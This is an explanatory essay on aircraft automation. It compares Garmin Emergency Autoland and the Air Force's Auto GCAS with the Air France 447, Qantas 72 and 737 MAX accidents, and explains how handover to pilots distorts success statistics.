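Autoland is unlikely to pick an airport that handles more than 15 million passengers a year. LaGuardia handles about twice that many, so Autoland would probably not have chosen the runways nearest to Flight 1549. The rule makes sense when a pilot is sick, because it keeps an aircraft that cannot follow controllers' instructions away from crowded airports, but it could be fatal for an aircraft without engine power.

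After activation, Autoland flies straight and level for 25 seconds while controllers move other traffic. It sets the emergency radar code and makes a Mayday call in a synthetic voice. In a second message, it reports "pilot incapacitation" and gives the aircraft's position, the chosen runway and the minutes to landing. It repeats this at intervals, and after landing it warns that the aircraft is blocking the runway. Passengers can talk to controllers, but Autoland cannot act on the replies.

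Emergency Autoland does not detect other aircraft or follow collision-avoidance instructions, and it will land even if something is blocking the runway. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* adds that if the system loses the satellite signal, the aircraft flies straight until the signal returns. The FAA's undated notice says the system does not check for closed runways, but the Civil Aviation Authority says recent versions do.

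Franklin (2021) warns in *Emergency Autoland*, an article for EASA, that Autoland may not work if the aircraft has mechanical problems, runs out of fuel, has controls that cannot move freely or loses its Garmin electronics. Engineers have since addressed some of these problems. According to FLYING, when one engine fails on the twin-engine King Air, the software tightens its limits on bank and pitch, and the automatic throttle leaves the failed engine's lever where it is. Autoland is still not designed to handle the loss of both engines. Its designers assumed a working aircraft with a disabled pilot, whereas Flight 1549 had pilots who could fly and an aircraft that had lost both engines.

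### A King Air over Colorado

On 20 December 2025, a King Air B200 left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. Its operator, Buffalo River Aviation, says the aircraft suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the emergency descent mode and Autoland engaged automatically. Autoland selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. The FAA told FLYING that the aircraft landed safely there at about 2.20 p.m., a little over half an hour after takeoff (*Garmin's Autoland Passes First Real-World Test*).

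Early reports, based on Garmin Autoland's automated radio message, said that the crew had been unable to fly. The operator's chief executive, Chris Townsley, denied this in a statement in King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*. He said that the pilots were conscious and deliberately left the system on. They were in cloud over mountains, picking up ice, and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. He also called the system "binary (all-or-nothing)", meaning that the pilots could not keep some of its help and do the rest themselves. They monitored it throughout, ready to take over.

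The maker and the authorities confirm only part of this account. Garmin called the flight the first start-to-finish use of Autoland in an actual emergency. According to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025), the FAA said that the pilot had lost contact with controllers and that it was investigating. The evidence that the pilots were fit to fly therefore comes mainly from their employer. The claim is plausible, since they had oxygen and the local fire service treated nobody. AIN (2025) reports that someone flew the aircraft on to Oklahoma City the next day at 11,000 feet. People can breathe at that height without a pressurised cabin, so the pressure fault may have remained, but the rest of the aircraft evidently worked.

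The case is good evidence that Autoland can work in bad weather over mountains, but it does not prove that the system saved two lives, because the pilots could probably have landed the plane themselves. The designers had planned for this emergency by making loss of pressure one of the triggers, but they had not planned for an able crew who left the system on. Franklin says that nobody should use Autoland when the pilot is fully capable of landing, and the radio message is written on the assumption that nobody will.

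Daleo (2026) reports in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* that this is still the only recorded activation in service. One success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5 per cent, so confidence in Autoland has to come from test landings and how well engineers understand the task.

A stronger argument for Autoland is the crash of a Cessna Citation jet that did not have it, which killed four people in Virginia in June 2023. The NTSB (2025) concluded that those aboard had probably lost consciousness from lack of oxygen. According to FLYING's *NTSB Releases Final Report on Crash That Prompted Panic, Killed 4*, the autopilot probably flew on until it could no longer keep control. It had no instruction to do anything else. Autoland would have had a good chance of landing the aircraft, provided nothing but the cabin pressure had failed.

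Some human pilots have also handled similar emergencies well. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2026) describes an Airbus A320neo whose crew began an emergency descent because the cabin was losing pressure. The captain noticed that the ditching button, which closes openings in the fuselage before a water landing, was on. When he switched it off, the pressure returned to normal. The crew levelled off at 20,000 feet, considered the situation, and flew on to their destination. Autoland would have landed the aircraft without identifying the cause. But the airline and Airbus later changed the de-icing checklist, which suggests that someone had left the button on by mistake and that human error probably caused the emergency.

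AIN's *NTSB* (2026) reports that a passenger who did not work as a pilot safely landed a King Air C90A in 2024 after the pilot's cardiac arrest. However often Autoland activates, engineers should not count every landing as a rescue, because someone on board might have landed the plane without it.

In 2024 a panel blew out of Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 shortly after takeoff from Portland, and the crew brought all 177 people back safely. The pilots' union ALPA (2025) cited the flight as an emergency "that no computer system could anticipate or handle". Four months after that statement, a computer handled a sudden loss of pressure in a King Air. The King Air had no hole in its side, so the emergencies were not equivalent, but the system's designers had plainly anticipated loss of pressure.

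### Pulling up before the ground

The US Air Force has a longer record of automatic rescues. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service on the F-16 fighter in 2014 and later on the F-35. It is designed to save pilots who black out in a hard turn, lose track of which way is up, or concentrate on a target for too long.

The software continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. It also calculates where the aircraft would go if it rolled upright and pulled up at about 5 g, five times the normal load. It takes control only when that escape path is about to come within a safety margin of the ground, then flies the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot.

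A rough formula shows how late it can wait. At speed v, with a dive angle γ and gravity G, a 5 g pull loses about

height lost = v² (1 − cos γ) / 4G

The divisor is 4G rather than 5G because about 1G of the pull is needed to support the aircraft's weight. The table is for an aircraft diving at 250 metres per second (about 490 knots) and leaves out the time needed to roll upright and build up the load.

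| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull-up | Further height lost per second of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 54 m | 65 m |
| 30° | 213 m | 125 m |
| 45° | 467 m | 177 m |
| 60° | 796 m | 217 m |

A pilot in a 45-degree dive at 1,000 metres has about three seconds to spare, and may be diving on purpose. A collision-avoidance system that intervened then would annoy pilots until they switched it off. The designers therefore ranked avoiding a collision third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. They made the system act only at the last moment, so when it activated, the pilot was very likely in trouble.

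In the early 2020s, the system's developers credited it with saving about a dozen F-16s and slightly more pilots, since some F-16s have two seats. In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona blacked out in a turn of more than 8 g. His jet was diving at over 600 knots when the system pulled it up, and he regained consciousness during the recovery. It is hard to dispute that the system saved him, because he was unconscious, but a few of the other pilots might have recovered unaided in the last second.

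Pulling up to avoid the ground is a narrow task that suits automation because the same manoeuvre is right in nearly every case, even when the cause of the dive and the terrain are unfamiliar. The system does depend on a working aircraft, an accurate map and a pilot who does not want to reach the surface. On Flight 1549, Sullenberger did want to reach it, so an automatic pull-up would have worked against his landing. Switching the system off whenever the wheels were down would not have helped, because he landed with them up.

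### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes at 35,000 feet. The readings disagreed, so the autopilot and automatic throttle disconnected. The flight software also switched to a simpler mode without stall protection, because that protection depended on measurements that were no longer reliable.

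The aircraft was flying normally. The procedure for unreliable airspeed is essentially to hold a known nose angle and engine power. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, slowed and stalled. The probes recovered within a minute, but the crew never understood that they were in a stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people aboard died.

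The French investigators found that the pilots had no training in handling this failure by hand at high altitude. The stall warning also misled them. It had sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the software treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silenced it. When the pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning started again. The designers had not expected an airliner to fly that slowly.

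The investigators examined more than a dozen earlier cases in which similar Airbuses had lost reliable airspeed in cruise, and those crews had kept control. In this case, the autopilot could not handle the failure, so it handed control to pilots who were also unprepared for it.

### Qantas Flight 72

On Qantas Flight 72, the flight software stayed engaged and acted on false data that it should have rejected. On 7 October 2008, the A330 was cruising off Western Australia with 315 people aboard when one of its three air-data units began to output brief false spikes. Some indicated that the wing was meeting the air at an impossibly steep angle. The flight computers twice pushed the nose down to prevent a stall, although the plane was not stalling. At least 119 people were hurt, many of them thrown against the ceiling.

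Airbus's engineers had designed the software to handle false spikes in the readings. When a reading jumped, the software ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds, then accepted current readings again. A single spike was therefore harmless, but the engineers had not foreseen that a second might be present just as the 1.2 seconds ended, in which case the software treated it as genuine.

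The captain pulled back on the stick, which had no effect at first, and then levelled the aircraft. The false command lasted only a moment, and the software's release of the controls also helped him recover. The crew then had the harder task of handling a stream of contradictory warnings without knowing whether the aircraft would dive again. They chose to land at the nearest suitable airport, Learmonth.

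The Australian investigators knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s in which this flaw had pushed the nose down. Even a long service record therefore can't prove that a system is free of such flaws.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two 737 MAX accidents killed 346 people, 189 on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and 157 on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser (the small wing at the tail) when the main wing met the air at too steep an angle. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors to measure that angle.

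On the Lion Air aircraft, a replacement sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the captain trimmed it back up with a switch. MCAS pushed it down again about five seconds after he stopped. He countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the sea.

Boeing had considered a false activation of MCAS on the 737 MAX. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and treat it as a runaway stabiliser, for which they had a procedure. The NTSB pointed out in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption without the other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off. In the real emergencies, the pilots also had to deal with a shaking control column and conflicting speed and altitude readings.

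The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft. With an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the electric trim and flew on to Jakarta. The Ethiopian crew also switched it off, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Only one of the three crews landed safely, which suggests that the emergency was survivable but difficult.

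### Whether better design removes such faults

A developer can reply, and be largely correct, that all three systems followed bad fixed rules that engineers have since corrected. Airlines replaced the probes, Airbus rewrote its filter, and Boeing's revised software compares both sensors and acts only once per event. One correction protects every aircraft of the type, whereas an airline has to train each new pilot. These systems were also far simpler than a proposed automated pilot, which could recognize that an aircraft cannot be in a steady cruise and a stall at the same time.

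The 737 MAX software relied on one sensor, but simply adding more would not have been enough. The A330 has three sets of air-data measurements, yet on Qantas 72 the comparison between them failed to catch false data from one unit, and on Air France 447 ice affected several probes at once. An automated pilot would do better to compare different kinds of evidence, for example by estimating airspeed from engine power, nose angle and satellite position. A learned controller needs the same protection because it uses the same instruments.

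Boeing's correction also leaves part of the problem to the crew. Comparing two sensors can reveal that one is wrong, but not which one, so MCAS switches off when they disagree and the pilots fly without it. This is a good solution with two pilots aboard, but an aircraft without pilots would need a system that could keep flying with uncertain data. The three failures are strong evidence that engineers can foresee a fault and still misjudge how it will unfold, though only weak evidence that automation must always fail in this way.

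### What handover does to the statistics

When an autopilot disconnects, whatever happens next is counted as the pilots' result. Suppose aircraft have 10,000 problems in flight. Automation resolves 9,900 and hands over the 100 hardest, and crews resolve 90 of those. The raw success rates are then 100 per cent for automation and 90 per cent for pilots. The table compares these results with what might have happened if either had handled all 10,000 problems. All the figures are invented.

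| Who flies | Saved, 9,900 easier problems | Saved, 100 hardest | Total saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation, then crews (the actual record) | 9,900 | 90 | 9,990 |
| Crews alone | 9,895 | 90 | 9,985 |
| Weaker automated pilot alone | 9,900 | 60 | 9,960 |
| Better automated pilot alone | 9,900 | 99 | 9,999 |

Automation never attempted the 100 hardest cases, so the actual record is consistent with either automated pilot. The weaker one would cause four times as many losses as the present arrangement, and the better one a tenth as many.

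The handover can also make pilots look worse than they are. On Flight 447 they had to take over at night, with failed instruments and less protection than usual, after hours of hardly touching the controls. If they had been flying by hand all along, they might have had a better feel for the aircraft, though they would also have been more tired. The pilot Alex Fiorini told a safety meeting on 19 October 2026 that crews must know when cockpit automation stops helping, according to Aviation Week's *Pilot Urges Fellow Aviators To Recognize Automation's Limits* (2026). That is sound advice, but the crew of Flight 447 had trouble because they did not know what the aircraft was doing, even though they knew the autopilot had disconnected.

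Autoland and Auto GCAS take over from a pilot who has failed, or seems to have, and the aircraft usually still works. Comparing their successes with pilots' results after an autopilot disconnection would favor the automated systems, because the pilots faced harder flying. Garmin's Phil Straub made a more modest claim for automation in Business Aviation Insider's *Advancing Safety Through Automation* (2021), saying that computers have limits too and that crews and automation can offset each other's limits.

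Developers could collect some of the missing evidence by having an automated pilot keep calculating what it would do after a handover, without moving the controls. Investigators could then compare the actions it would have taken with the crew's. The comparison would be most reliable in the first few seconds, before the crew had flown the aircraft somewhere the program might never have taken it. After that, only a simulator could show how the program's own flight would have ended.
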